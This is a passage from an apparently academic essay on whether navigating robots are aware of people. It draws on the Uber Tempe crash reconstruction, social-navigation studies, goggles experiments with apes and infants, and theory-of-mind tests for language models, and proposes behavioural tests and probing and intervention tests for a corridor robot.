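Robot A could fail in the same way. If the woman stops to read a notice and the detector drops her from the list, the planner treats that part of the corridor as empty. Robot B might not identify her as a person, but it would still have the distances to her legs. In the terms used earlier, JESSI can lose fact-awareness of someone and keep a state that carries information about the thing in its way. An explicit list makes it easier to say what a robot represents, but it doesn't make the robot safer if the planner relies on the list alone.

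### A woman classified as a vehicle

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The car worked much like Robot A. It detected objects, sorted them into classes, predicted their paths and planned around them. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software recorded about her:

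| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
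| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It used an object's class to predict where the object would go. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane, and it assigned no goal to anything classed as "other". Each time the class changed, it also stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road.

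The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then held off braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added to avoid sudden manoeuvres after false alarms. By then it was too late to stop. A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact, when the class changed to "bicycle", would have left enough room, because the car was nearly 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's own limits on braking.

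The misclassification was one of several failures. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's software drove. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and that braking avoided the collision in 17 of them.

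Still, the crash is a clear case of a system representing something without representing it stably as a person. The car had explicit entries about the woman, and its planner used them, but they were false. The system also didn't keep her history when it moved her from one class to another, so it lacked roughly the kind of constancy that Burge requires for perception. An engineer who found such entries in the car's memory could truthfully say that the car had detected her, but it would be misleading to say that it was aware of a woman crossing the road.

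The car might have avoided her without recognising her as a person, because an unclassified object that has moved steadily sideways for three seconds will probably keep moving. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later changed the software to use an object's earlier positions even after its class changes. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version and reported that it would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. But that version also classified her correctly, 4.5 seconds before impact, so the simulation doesn't show which improvement would have saved her.

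### Positions, velocities and training

Work with a real robot showed that taking people's movement into account can matter a great deal. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave a policy the positions and velocities of up to 20 people and a map of where the robot could go. The policy was trained on 33.8 hours of video that people had filmed while walking through cities. Software recovered the pedestrians' paths from each video, and a simulator replayed those paths while the robot moved freely among the pedestrians.

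On a four-legged robot, the learned policy completed 19 of 20 trials without hitting anything fixed or coming within 0.3 metres of a person. A conventional planner, which treated people as occupied squares on a map and ignored their velocities, completed 8. The planner often held its course until somebody was close, whereas the learned policy slowed down or moved aside earlier.

The two systems differed in more than their information about people, so this is a weaker argument for Robot A's design than it looks. Wang and colleagues also tested a policy that had the same inputs but had trained among pedestrians controlled by a predictive model, and it completed 15 trials. Changing only the training therefore made a difference of four trials, though with so few trials some of that could be chance. In a separate simulator, their policy reached 81.2% success against 75.0% for the best rival. The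 researchers gave every system in that simulator the true positions of the people, so the result compares ways of training and planning, and we can't learn from it whether a robot needs the positions.

The replayed pedestrians never reacted to the robot, so the policy could learn from them how people move, but not how they respond to a robot, let alone what they expect of one. By Kambhampati's standard, this policy hardly counts as human-aware, yet it outperformed the policy trained among simulated people who did react.

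### Sensing legs without a detector

*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) presents CALF, which is probably the closest real counterpart to Robot B here. CALF was built for a scanner at ankle height and turns its last three scans into commands, without a stage that detects or tracks people. During training, the simulator rewarded it for stopping when somebody was within 1.5 metres in front of it. The reward applied only to people, but the scans given to the network contained no labels.

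Most simulators represent a pedestrian as a single disc. Vaglio and colleagues instead simulated two legs, with one foot planted while the other swings forward. They trained one copy of the network among legs and another among discs, then tested both among legs:

| Result | Trained among legs | Trained among discs |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 95.1% | 73.1% |
| Hit an obstacle, or a person it should have stopped for | 3.3% | 24.5% |
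| Stopped when someone was close in front (share of time) | 32.4% | 2.9% |
| Average closest distance to a person | 0.38 metres | 0.25 metres |

Unlike the two-constant robot, the leg-trained network must therefore use something about how legs look or move in a scan. Stopping, clearance and collisions all got worse together in the disc-trained copy, which is some evidence that they depend on a single internal state. But they would also get worse together if twenty separate links had all adjusted to discs, and neural networks often do badly on inputs unlike those they trained on. The comparison also did not test whether the leg-trained network would stop for a pair of chair legs.

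### A student that never sees skeletons

Some engineers try to give a network information about people during training and then remove the source of that information. *HUMAIN* (Song, Le and colleagues, 2026) trains two networks to plan a robot's path over the next three seconds. The teacher network receives camera images, the robot's recent path, its goal, and the position, facing direction and skeleton of up to ten people. Each skeleton has 30 points on the head, torso, arms and legs. The student network receives only the images and the goal.

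The student learns to reproduce the path that a human operator chose, and also to match the teacher's internal state. If $z_T$ is a list of activations from late in the teacher, $z_S$ is the student's own summary of the scene, and $\phi$ is a learned conversion between the two, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{path}} + \lambda \left\| \phi(z_S) - z_T \right\|^2$$

where $L_{\text{path}}$ is the error in the planned path and $\lambda$ sets how much the matching counts.

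The student copies a network that received explicit information about people, but that doesn't mean the student must represent them. The teacher was trained only to predict the robot's path, so $z_T$ need contain only information that helped with that prediction. If "keep left" was all that mattered about the woman, $z_T$ may not encode her posture, and the student could match $z_T$ without representing her posture either.

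But the student doesn't obviously lack information. Song and colleagues produced the skeletons by running other software on the camera images, so most of the information in the skeletons was already in the images. A network given only images could in principle recover it.

The skeletons made very little difference. The student's planned path was on average 0.585 metres from the operator's when the teacher had trained without them, and 0.578 metres when it had trained with them. That improvement of 7 millimetres is small compared with the variation in errors, which was typically more than a third of a metre from case to case. The average error in heading was very slightly worse with skeletons. So either the images already supplied what the student needed, or the operators' paths seldom depended on posture. When Song and colleagues also had the teacher predict where people would walk, the student's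 error rose to 0.594 metres. They suspect that the two tasks conflicted during training.

In a trial on a real robot, HUMAIN steered left when a person approached diagonally from the right, and right when the person came from the left. Song and colleagues suggest that HUMAIN inferred which way the person intended to go. The two-constant robot would make the same turns, because it always turns towards the side with more room.

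*From Cognition to Precognition* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) puts more direct pressure on a network to represent people. It trains a system called Falcon to steer from depth images while extra networks use Falcon's internal state to count the people, locate them and predict their paths. The extra networks operate only during training, so Falcon is trained somewhat like Robot A but runs like Robot B. Success at the extra tasks is imperfect evidence of what the internal state contains. The network that predicted paths was given the number of people and their positions by the simulator, so it didn't have to get those facts from Falcon. Probes and interventions would be needed to find out whether Falcon uses whatever information about people its internal state does contain.

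### What the scores measure

All of these scores measure behavior, and most differ little between the two designs. Systems of the same design can differ far more. In the tests by Vaglio and colleagues, a simpler network with no detector reached the goal in only 64.5% of runs, about 31 percentage points less often than CALF, which also has no detector. By comparison, JESSI and the safeguarded plain network were 1.3 points apart.

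A single score can also mislead, because a robot can respect personal space most of the time and still hit people often. *NavThinker* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems in simulated homes and offices. One was A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route, which doesn't predict how people will move. It respected personal space 90.4% of the time, slightly more than Falcon (89.8%) or the paper's own system (89.9%), which predicts how the scene will change after each possible action. But A* hit people in 54.8% of runs, compared with 41.2% for Falcon and 39.1% for the paper's system. Both results are possible because nobody is near the robot for most of a run. In a 20-second run with one 2-second encounter, a robot that keeps its distance the rest of the time scores 90%, whether the encounter ends in a close pass or a collision.

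Scores for politeness have a similar weakness, because a robot that is standing still gets a perfect score for yielding. In the tests of CALF, the dynamic window approach stopped for people in front of it 64.5% of the time, twice as often as CALF did. But it also ran out of time in 20.1% of runs, and Vaglio and colleagues suspect that some of its stops were freezing rather than giving way.

Comparing a robot with a human operator, as Song and colleagues do, avoids rewarding a robot for freezing. But *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation* (2023), using the SCAND recordings on which HUMAIN was trained, found that planners based only on geometry choose much the same paths as human operators in many social situations. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) puts the share at up to 80% of the scenarios. Song and colleagues removed scenes with nobody within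 15 metres and scenes where the robot hardly turned, which probably excludes some of the easy cases. Where geometry is enough, a robot can match a considerate human operator without distinguishing people from furniture, so only the remaining encounters could reveal whether it makes that distinction.

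## Behavioural tests of awareness

A robot can score well on navigation without distinguishing people from furniture, so a test of awareness has to use situations designed for the purpose. Freedman considers a simple test based on the idea that a human-aware system should treat people as individuals. The system passes if there are at least two people to whom it responds differently when all its other inputs are the same.

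Write $f$ for the system, $x_1, \dots, x_k$ for its ordinary inputs, $H$ for the set of all humans, and $c(h)$ for the context of a person $h$, such as their perspective, their history and what is around them. The system passes if there are two people $h_1$ and $h_2$ in $H$ for whom

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_k, c(h_1), h_1) \neq f(x_1, \dots, x_k, c(h_2), h_2)$$

Freedman calls the belief behind this test oversimplified and gives a counterexample in each direction. A random number generator passes the test without using any of its inputs. If it picks one of ten answers at random, two people will get different answers nine times in ten. In the other direction, Freedman imagines a system that thinks hard about each person before deciding whether to break Asimov's laws, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. This system is probably human-aware, but it fails the test because it never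 finds a reason to harm anyone and so always reaches the same answer.

More testing would help with both. Over many trials, the generator's answers would have the same spread for every person. The other system fails on only one question and might well recommend different birthday presents to different people.

A harder problem is that a person, such as the woman in the corridor, affects Robots A and B only through the robots' scans. If two people produced the same series of scans, both robots would have to treat them the same, and both would fail the test. If the scans count as part of the context instead, even the two-constant robot passes, because a wider person leaves less clearance. The test then requires little more than sensitivity.

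### Reading minds or reading behaviour

Psychologists who study animals have worked on a similar problem since 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. In one set of experiments, a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room while someone hid food in one of two cups. The subordinate was less likely to go for the food if the dominant had also watched. The subordinate may have understood what its rival had seen and therefore knew, but this behaviour alone does not establish that.

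Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argue in *Chimpanzee minds* that no experiment of this kind can support that conclusion. A chimpanzee could rely on the rule that a dominant who was present and facing the food when it was hidden will probably go after it. The experimenters tried a control in which one dominant, Joe, watched the hiding and another, Mary, came into the room afterwards. But the same rule covers this case, since Joe was present when the food was hidden and Mary wasn't.

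The argument is general. Let $b$ be everything that an animal can observe about another's behaviour and surroundings. A mind-reader infers a mental state $m = u(b)$ and then chooses an action $a = w(m)$. A behaviour-reader could go straight from $b$ to $a$ by the combined rule

$$a = w(u(b))$$

and would do the same thing every time. Povinelli and Vonk add that the mind-reader needs the category of behaviour anyway. It can't work out that Joe saw the food without registering that Joe was facing it, and registering that is already enough to predict what Joe will do. They accept that chimpanzees have something like Whiten's intervening variables, but think these may stand only for kinds of behaviour. More controls won't help, because each one gives the animal another observable difference to use. "Control will chase control with no end in sight," they write.

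The objection threatens some claims about Robot B more than others. A robot that reads behaviour and knows nothing of minds could still be aware that somebody is there, and would lack only awareness of what that person sees or believes. But the same argument also applies to awareness that somebody is there, because a robot has to recognise people from surfaces, and a rule about surfaces could in principle do whatever a person-detector does.

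### The goggles test

Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, proposed a solution that builds on suggestions by several others. Researchers would give an animal an experience that it can't get by watching anyone else, then test whether it expects others to have the same experience.

A chimpanzee first learns to put on two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. It can see through only one pair, which is the red pair for half of the animals and the blue pair for the other half. From the outside, the pairs differ only in colour. The chimpanzee never watches anybody else wear them.

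The chimpanzee then learns a game with four containers and two trainers. One trainer leaves while a third person hides food in a container. When the trainer comes back, each trainer points to a container, and the chimpanzee gets a reward if it chooses the one that the trainer who stayed is pointing to. On occasional trials, both trainers stay but wear goggles while the third person hides the food. If the chimpanzee has the concept of seeing, it should now trust the trainer wearing the see-through pair. The rewards on these trials don't favour either trainer, so the chimpanzee can't learn the answer during the test.

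Povinelli and Vonk recommend a version with red and blue buckets that go over the head. They say the cue in any such test must be arbitrary, and the subject must never have seen how others behave in connection with it. The second condition excludes an earlier experiment in which chimpanzees chose whether to beg from someone with a bucket over her head or someone with a bucket on her shoulder. The chimpanzees showed no preference, but if they had, it might have come from learning in everyday life how people with covered faces behave.

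#### Results in infants

In 2011, Atsushi Senju's team ran a version with 36 infants aged 18 months. Half played with an opaque blindfold, and the other half played with a see-through one that looked the same. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues later adapted this version for apes in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*.

All the infants then watched the same video. A puppet put a toy into the left of two boxes, a woman put on what looked like the same blindfold, and the puppet took the toy away. When she removed the blindfold, a light and a chime signalled that she was about to reach for the toy. Of the 18 infants who had learned that the blindfold was opaque, 14 looked first towards the left box, as if they expected her to search there. Only 6 of the other 18 did. The woman's behaviour could not explain the difference, because both groups saw the same video.

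But later studies cast doubt on the method. The 2011 experiment used a looking test introduced in 2007. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated that test as closely as they could with 160 toddlers and found no evidence that the toddlers anticipated the action at all. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested 703 adults and 521 toddlers across many laboratories. The adults' looking differed depending on whether someone knew where an object was, but the toddlers' looking did not differ in the way the researchers had predicted. Neither study used blindfolds, so neither directly refutes the 2011 result, but they make it look less secure, as it rests on a difference between two groups of 18 infants.

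#### Results in apes

Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, gave chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda two tasks. In one, 25 chimpanzees learned that a face mask was either opaque or see-through. An experimenter then held the mask to her face and turned towards one of two toys. The chimpanzees followed her gaze in about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced.

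The other task involved stealing food. An experimenter sat behind two boxes and pulled the food away if she could see a hand reaching for it. One box had an opaque lid. The other had a mesh lid that the experimenter could always see through. The chimpanzees could see through it when it was open, but it looked opaque from their side when it was closed. The 18 chimpanzees in this test chose the opaque box about 56% of the time, or in about 13.4 of their 24 trials on average, where guessing would give 12. They showed no preference when she left the room. They did no better when the second lid was plainly transparent, so the small effect may be due more to the difficulty of the game than to the mesh.

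Kano and colleagues tested 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans with a cloth barrier. The apes learned that it was either opaque or see-through from close up, and then watched a video in which a man hid behind it while an ape-like character moved an object and took it away. When he came back and reached towards the middle of two boxes, the researchers measured how long each ape looked at the target, the box where he had last seen the object, and at the other box:

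$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{time on target} - \text{time on other}}{\text{time on target} + \text{time on other}}$$

An ape that looked at the target for 3 seconds and the other box for 1 second would score 0.5. Seventeen apes looked at neither box, so they had no score. Among the other 30, those that knew the barrier as opaque favoured the target more than those that knew it as see-through (p = 0.033). But the two groups did not differ in where they looked first.

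Chimpanzees failed one task and narrowly passed another, and a mixed group of apes passed on one of two measures. This is weak evidence that apes apply their own experience to others.

#### A rule that still fits

Even a large effect could come from an ape that only reads behaviour. The ape may learn only whether the barrier blocks a straight line between eyes and objects. Kano and colleagues give the rule it would then need: agents search in the last place to which they had an unblocked line of sight, given what the ape has learned about the barrier. Karg and colleagues admit a similar possibility. Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, argues that the experiment Povinelli and Vonk propose is open to their own criticism, and recommends studying whether animals look for explanations when somebody behaves oddly.

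The goggles test still rules out the explanation that apes rely on a simple rule that people look for things where they last faced them, because that rule predicts the same behaviour in both groups. Under any replacement rule, the ape has to apply what it learned about its own view to someone else's, which is much of what most people mean by understanding that others see.

The remaining difference may not matter much for a robot in a corridor. If the robot can work out whether the woman has a clear line of sight to it, it can slow down when she doesn't. It would go wrong mainly when she has a clear view but is reading her phone.

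### Theory-of-mind tests for language models

People who test language models have much the same dispute, complicated by the fact that a model may have been trained on the text of the test. In the classic test, the Sally-Anne task, Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. Children are asked where Sally will look for it, and those who answer "on the table" seem to understand that she has a false belief.

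Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that researchers disagree about whether these models have theory of mind largely because they mean different things by the term. A model could match people in the mental states it infers from an action, or in the computation it uses to infer them. Most of the evidence for theory of mind in models concerns matching answers. For example, GPT-4, a 2023 model, solved 75% of one set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. Most of the evidence against it comes from altered tasks designed to expose a different computation.

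Hu and colleagues prefer to compare computations, and illustrate why with the mirror test. An experimenter puts a red dot on an animal's forehead and shows it a mirror. If the animal touches its forehead, it seems to recognise itself. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the test, but nobody should conclude that it recognises itself, or that people who pass follow the same rule.

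They also warn about "training away", in which developers correct a model on the examples it got wrong. A look-up table that gained a line for every multiplication problem it failed would score higher without learning to multiply. The same could happen to Robot B if its engineers added every failed test to its training.

Failures can mislead too. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to predict what she thinks is inside. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, models that had done well before still answered "chocolate". People also do worse on such altered versions, though not as badly as the models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag, so it may fail because it hasn't learned enough about plastic, not because it can't represent beliefs.

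In the corridor, we need to know whether Robot B uses something better than a rule like the red-dot robot's. We don't need to compare its computations with those of humans, because it could be aware of people in its own way.

#### Predicting people and adapting to them

A model may also predict somebody correctly and then ignore its own prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. They had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured how far each model fell short of the best possible play, on average per round:

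$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^* - r_t\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $r_t$ is the model's score in round $t$, and $r_t^*$ is the best player's score in that round. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the best player always plays paper and scores 1 each round. Someone who plays all three moves equally often averages 0, which is 1 less than the best player.

| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Shortfall per round | Shortfall if it had acted on its predictions |
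|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Simple trial-and-error program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted what was coming nearly every time but played almost as if it hadn't. The models tested date from 2023 and current ones are far more capable, so the result shows that a model can predict well without acting on its predictions, but this may no longer be true of current models. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats this gap between prediction and action as a deeper criticism of such tests than leaked answers, and *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark based on dialogues, builds the distinction into its tasks.

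The trial-and-error program adapted better than any of the language models. It learned which move to play from the scores it received, and used a tally of past moves only to predict its opponent. Riemer and colleagues say that functional theory of mind doesn't require a model of the other agent's mind. A functional test therefore suits a robot that can't speak, but passing one wouldn't prove that the robot represents anybody's thoughts. Robot B would fail a simple functional test because its weights are fixed and its input covers only half a second, so it can't learn that Maria always stops to talk.

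#### What the newest results add

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on false-belief tasks rises with model size in the Olmo2 family of language models. The researchers also asked the models about the character who moved the object and therefore knew where it was. A model can answer that question by following the story, without attributing a belief that differs from the facts. Such controls help distinguish a failure to understand minds from a failure to track who put what where.

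*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines how a model gets the right answer. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one group of internal components tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and another group retrieves the answer. The comparison tasks included false photographs. Photographs have no mind, but a photograph of the sandwich on the table becomes out of date when Anne moves the sandwich, just as Sally's belief does.

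This is an example of the behaviour-reading problem. The model does more than repeat memorised answers, but much of what it does may not be specific to reasoning about minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also does something specific to beliefs. Relying on general abilities need not count against the model, because people may rely on them for such tasks too.

### Four tests for a corridor robot

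Some researchers have begun to adapt these methods to artificial agents. *EnactToM* (2026) is a benchmark of functional theory of mind for agents with bodies, and *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* adapts the infants' blindfold task to test an artificial model. Robots A and B would need simpler tests first, because we don't yet know whether Robot B registers people at all.

One test compares a person with a moving box. The engineers mount a box with two leg-width posts on a low trolley, so that its outline at shin height matches a person's. A motor pulls it along the corridor at 1.2 metres per second. On other runs, a woman walks the same path at the same speed and doesn't react to the robot. Unlike her legs, the posts never swing past each other. If they copied that motion exactly, the scans would be identical and no robot with only a laser scanner could tell the box from the woman.

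Suppose the robot leaves the woman 1.0 metre on average and the box 0.6 metres, and that the distance typically varies by 0.15 metres from run to run. With 20 runs of each, the standard error of the difference is

$$0.15 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{20}} \approx 0.047 \text{ metres}$$

The difference of 0.4 metres is more than eight times as large, so chance can't explain it. That rules out a random number generator and any rule that uses only clearance, outline and speed. A rule based on the rhythm of walking would still fit the result. The engineers could then test the robot with swinging mechanical legs and with a person in a wheelchair. If it makes room for the mechanical legs but not the wheelchair, it is probably responding to walking rather than to people.

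**A person disappears behind a pillar.** The woman walks behind a pillar 2.4 metres wide. She should come out after 2 seconds if she walks at 1.2 metres per second, or after 3 seconds at 0.8. The engineers note when and where the robot makes room. They also run the test with an empty corridor, because a robot that slows down at every pillar would otherwise appear to remember her. After she disappears and before they take the measurement, they move the robot back to the middle of the corridor so that its position can't serve as a reminder.

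If the robot makes room only when somebody has gone behind the pillar, it must be using more than the current scan. If it also makes room later for the slower walker, it is doing more than waiting a fixed time after something vanishes. But it could be tracking any moving thing, so the engineers should send the box behind the pillar too.

**A new cue for one response.** A volunteer wears a wide cardboard tube around both legs. The engineers check that the robot doesn't treat the tube as a person, then train it to slow down for the tube without correcting anything else it does. If the robot also begins to shift sideways, wait, and avoid cutting across the volunteer's path, a separate link from each cue to each response can't easily explain the change.

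But slowing down might itself cause the other responses, since a slower robot has more time to move aside. The engineers can check this by training a second copy of the robot to slow down for a wet-floor sign. If that copy starts to make all the same responses to the sign, the transfer probably has nothing to do with people. If only the first copy shows the transfer, the case for a shared state that covers people becomes much stronger.

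A robot should be more careful around someone who can't see it coming. Engineers could test this by hanging a solid panel at head height, which would block a person's view of the robot while still letting its scanner detect their shins. But if people often stepped out from behind such panels during training, the robot may have learned to slow down near panels without any information about what people can see. Povinelli and Vonk's objection applies here too, so the engineers would need a robot version of the goggles test.

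The engineers add a second scanner at head height and hang up two panels, one solid and one mesh. Laser light passes through the mesh from straight ahead but not from an angle. Seen from an angle, the panels differ only in the width of their frames, and the engineers swap the widths for half of the robots. With nobody else around, the robot parks in front of each panel and finds that its upper scanner can measure the corridor beyond the mesh. Later it approaches from an angle while the woman stands behind one of the panels, facing it.

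If the robot slows down more when she is behind the solid panel, it can't be using a rule about how people behind such panels behave, because it has never encountered anyone behind one. As with the apes, it could still be reasoning about lines of sight rather than about seeing.

| Test | Two-constant robot | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person against box | Treats them alike | Treats them differently, unless its detector takes the posts for legs | Unknown |
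| Hidden behind a pillar | Doesn't respond to her | Makes room where she should come out | Doesn't respond to her |
| New cue for slowing | Can't learn it | Makes every response, if the engineers add the tube to its detector | Unknown |
| Blocked line of sight | Treats the panels alike | Treats the panels alike | Treats them alike while its weights stay fixed |

Because Robot B has a short input and fixed weights, its results on the pillar and panel tests are predetermined, so the engineers would need a version with memory for these tests. The results of the other two tests could surprise them.

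A failure is harder to interpret than a success. Robot A might represent people and still treat the box as one because its detector made a mistake. A very cautious robot might also give everything a metre of room, and so fail in the same way as Freedman's system that always reaches the same answer.

No set of such tests can exclude every possible rule, because one could always add a line to Block's table. But the four tests together are more demanding than any one of them. A rule that passes them all has to distinguish walkers from boxes, keep track of walkers that are out of sight, and connect a new cue to old responses. Such a rule would do much of what we wanted a representation of people to do.

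### What people think a robot has noticed

An easier test would be to ask the woman whether she thought the robot had noticed her, but people often react to robots as though the robots had minds. One owner of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, said, "I feel I care about him as a pal."

Clark and Fischer (2023) argue in *On depicting social agents* that social robots depict social agents, much as an actor depicts Hamlet. People become immersed in the scene and respond to the character, while knowing that the robot is a machine. Their emotions are real, just as someone who cries at a film is really sad, but these emotions aren't evidence that what is depicted is real.

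Depictions can also mislead people about what a robot detects. The humanoid robot Nao has what look like eyes, but its cameras are in its mouth and forehead, and its "ears" are loudspeakers. Suppose the engineers glue the same plastic eyes to Robot A, Robot B and the two-constant robot, and passers-by then say that all three seem more aware of them. The eyes have changed people's impressions without changing the robots' computation.

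Several critics reply that people treat social robots as real social agents, not as depictions. Clark and Fischer answer that if people *see* a robot as a real agent, it isn't one. This doesn't seem to follow, because a patient can see a doctor as a real doctor and be right. Clark and Fischer also define a genuine social agent as a living being that can interact socially with humans, which excludes every robot. Their account explains why people's reactions are weak evidence that a robot is aware of them, but it can't show that the robot is unaware.

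Immersion can also break down. When a robot stops moving, people have to decide whether the character has fallen asleep or the battery has died, and Clark and Fischer note that they may switch between these interpretations within minutes. The woman's answer to "Did it notice you?" may therefore depend on whether she is thinking about the character or the machine. Finding out whether she would step in front of it might be more informative. Even then, her confidence would be evidence only of what she believes, and people in the perceptual crossing experiment often felt a partner's presence quite clearly when they were wrong.

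Impressions are still worth collecting, because a robot that seems to have noticed people when it hasn't is dangerous. Freedman recommends involving people throughout a robot's development, including through Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden human operator controls the robot. The operator's choices can serve as a benchmark for the software. In the corridor, a hidden operator who watches through a camera is aware of the woman. If she can't tell the operator's driving from Robot B's, Robot B drives considerately enough to seem aware of her. The two-constant robot might also seem aware of her when the corridor is quiet.

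## Tests that look inside the system

We can ask a hidden operator what she noticed in the corridor. Robot B can't answer, but its engineers can record every activation in its network while it drives, change some of them, and run the same scene again, which nobody can do with an operator or a chimpanzee.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact from the system's recorded activity. An intervention changes that activity to see whether behaviour changes as predicted.

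### Reading "person ahead" from Robot B

The engineers send Robot B down the corridor 200 times, with somebody walking ahead of it in half of the runs. For each scan, they save the activations of a middle layer with 100 units as a list $z$. They use a ceiling camera, which sends nothing to the robot, to label each scan 1 if a person is within 4 metres ahead and 0 otherwise.

They then train a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

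$$s = w \cdot z + b$$

The probe outputs "person" if $s$ is above zero. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, and Robot B's own weights stay fixed. A probe can find a fact that is spread over several units, as in the earlier pair with activations $p + q$ and $p - q$.

The engineers train the probe on 150 runs and test it on the other 50. They don't split any run between training and testing, because neighbouring scans are nearly identical and the probe could then do well by matching test scans to training scans from the same run. Suppose it labels 95% of the test scans correctly.

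The woman's legs are already in the scan, so the engineers also train a probe on the raw scans. If that probe gets 90%, the network has made people only a little easier to detect. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison throughout, and reports how much better a probe does on a network's activity than on its inputs. Robot B's engineers should also probe a copy of the network with random weights, since even random mixing can make a fact easier to read. If they shuffle the labels and accuracy doesn't fall to about 50%, something is wrong with the test.

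The probe may also be reading something that only correlates with people. Liao and Cao checked for this in a robot policy called Octo-Small. A probe recovered about 39% of the variation in the previous camera image, but only about 2% after they removed everything the current image could predict. Robot B's engineers could similarly remove whatever the distance to the nearest surface predicts and see how much the probe still recovers. They should also move the leg-width box from the behavioural tests past the robot. If the probe outputs "person" for the box, it has found a detector of leg-width moving things.

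Researchers have used such methods on navigating agents for some years. In 2023, Wijmans and colleagues read maps of the surroundings from the memory of blind simulated agents that sensed only their own movement.

Even a probe that passes every check shows only that the layer carries the information in a form that is easy to read. Engineers built the probe, and the network's later layers may not use the information it detects. Similarly, TN's amygdala carried information about eye contact that he could hardly use.

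A robot arm gives a possible example. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe on π0.5, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The probe estimates how much of the task remains, and a monitor raises an alarm when the estimate falls behind schedule. Given a random failed run and a random successful one, the monitor gives the failed run the higher alarm score about 79% of the time in simulation and 78% on real robots. So the policy's activity helps reveal that a task has stalled, even in runs where the policy fails to recover. But the monitor also uses a clock, so only part of this result can come from information that the policy contains but doesn't use.

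### Making the robot yield to nobody

To find out whether Robot B uses the information, the engineers clear the corridor and push the layer's activity in the direction that the probe associates with people:

$$z' = z + \alpha \frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

Suppose the probe's score averages −3 in an empty corridor and +3 when someone is ahead, and that $w$ has length 2. Each unit of $\alpha$ raises the score by 2, so $\alpha = 3$ raises the empty-corridor average from −3 to +3. If the later layers use this activity to detect people, the robot should now slow down even when the corridor is empty.

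Slowing down isn't enough to show that the direction represents a person, because the direction may just mean something like "go slower". The engineers should also look for the robot's other responses to people, such as waiting before a narrow stretch and not cutting across the path where a person would be. Better still, they could train a second probe for which side the person is on. If they then move the imaginary person from right to left, the robot should swerve the other way. A push of the same size in a random direction should do none of this, and smaller pushes in the probes' directions should have smaller effects.

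The opposite test is to take the information away while somebody is there, preferably in a simulator. The engineers subtract the part of the activity that lies along $w$:

$$z' = z - \frac{w \cdot z}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

The probe's score is then the same for every scan. If the robot now treats the simulated woman as it treats a pillar, its considerate driving depended on that direction.

If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may carry the same information in several places. In a study described below, removing a single internal feature from robot policies had no effect on 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the policy. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because a linear probe misses information that the network stores nonlinearly.

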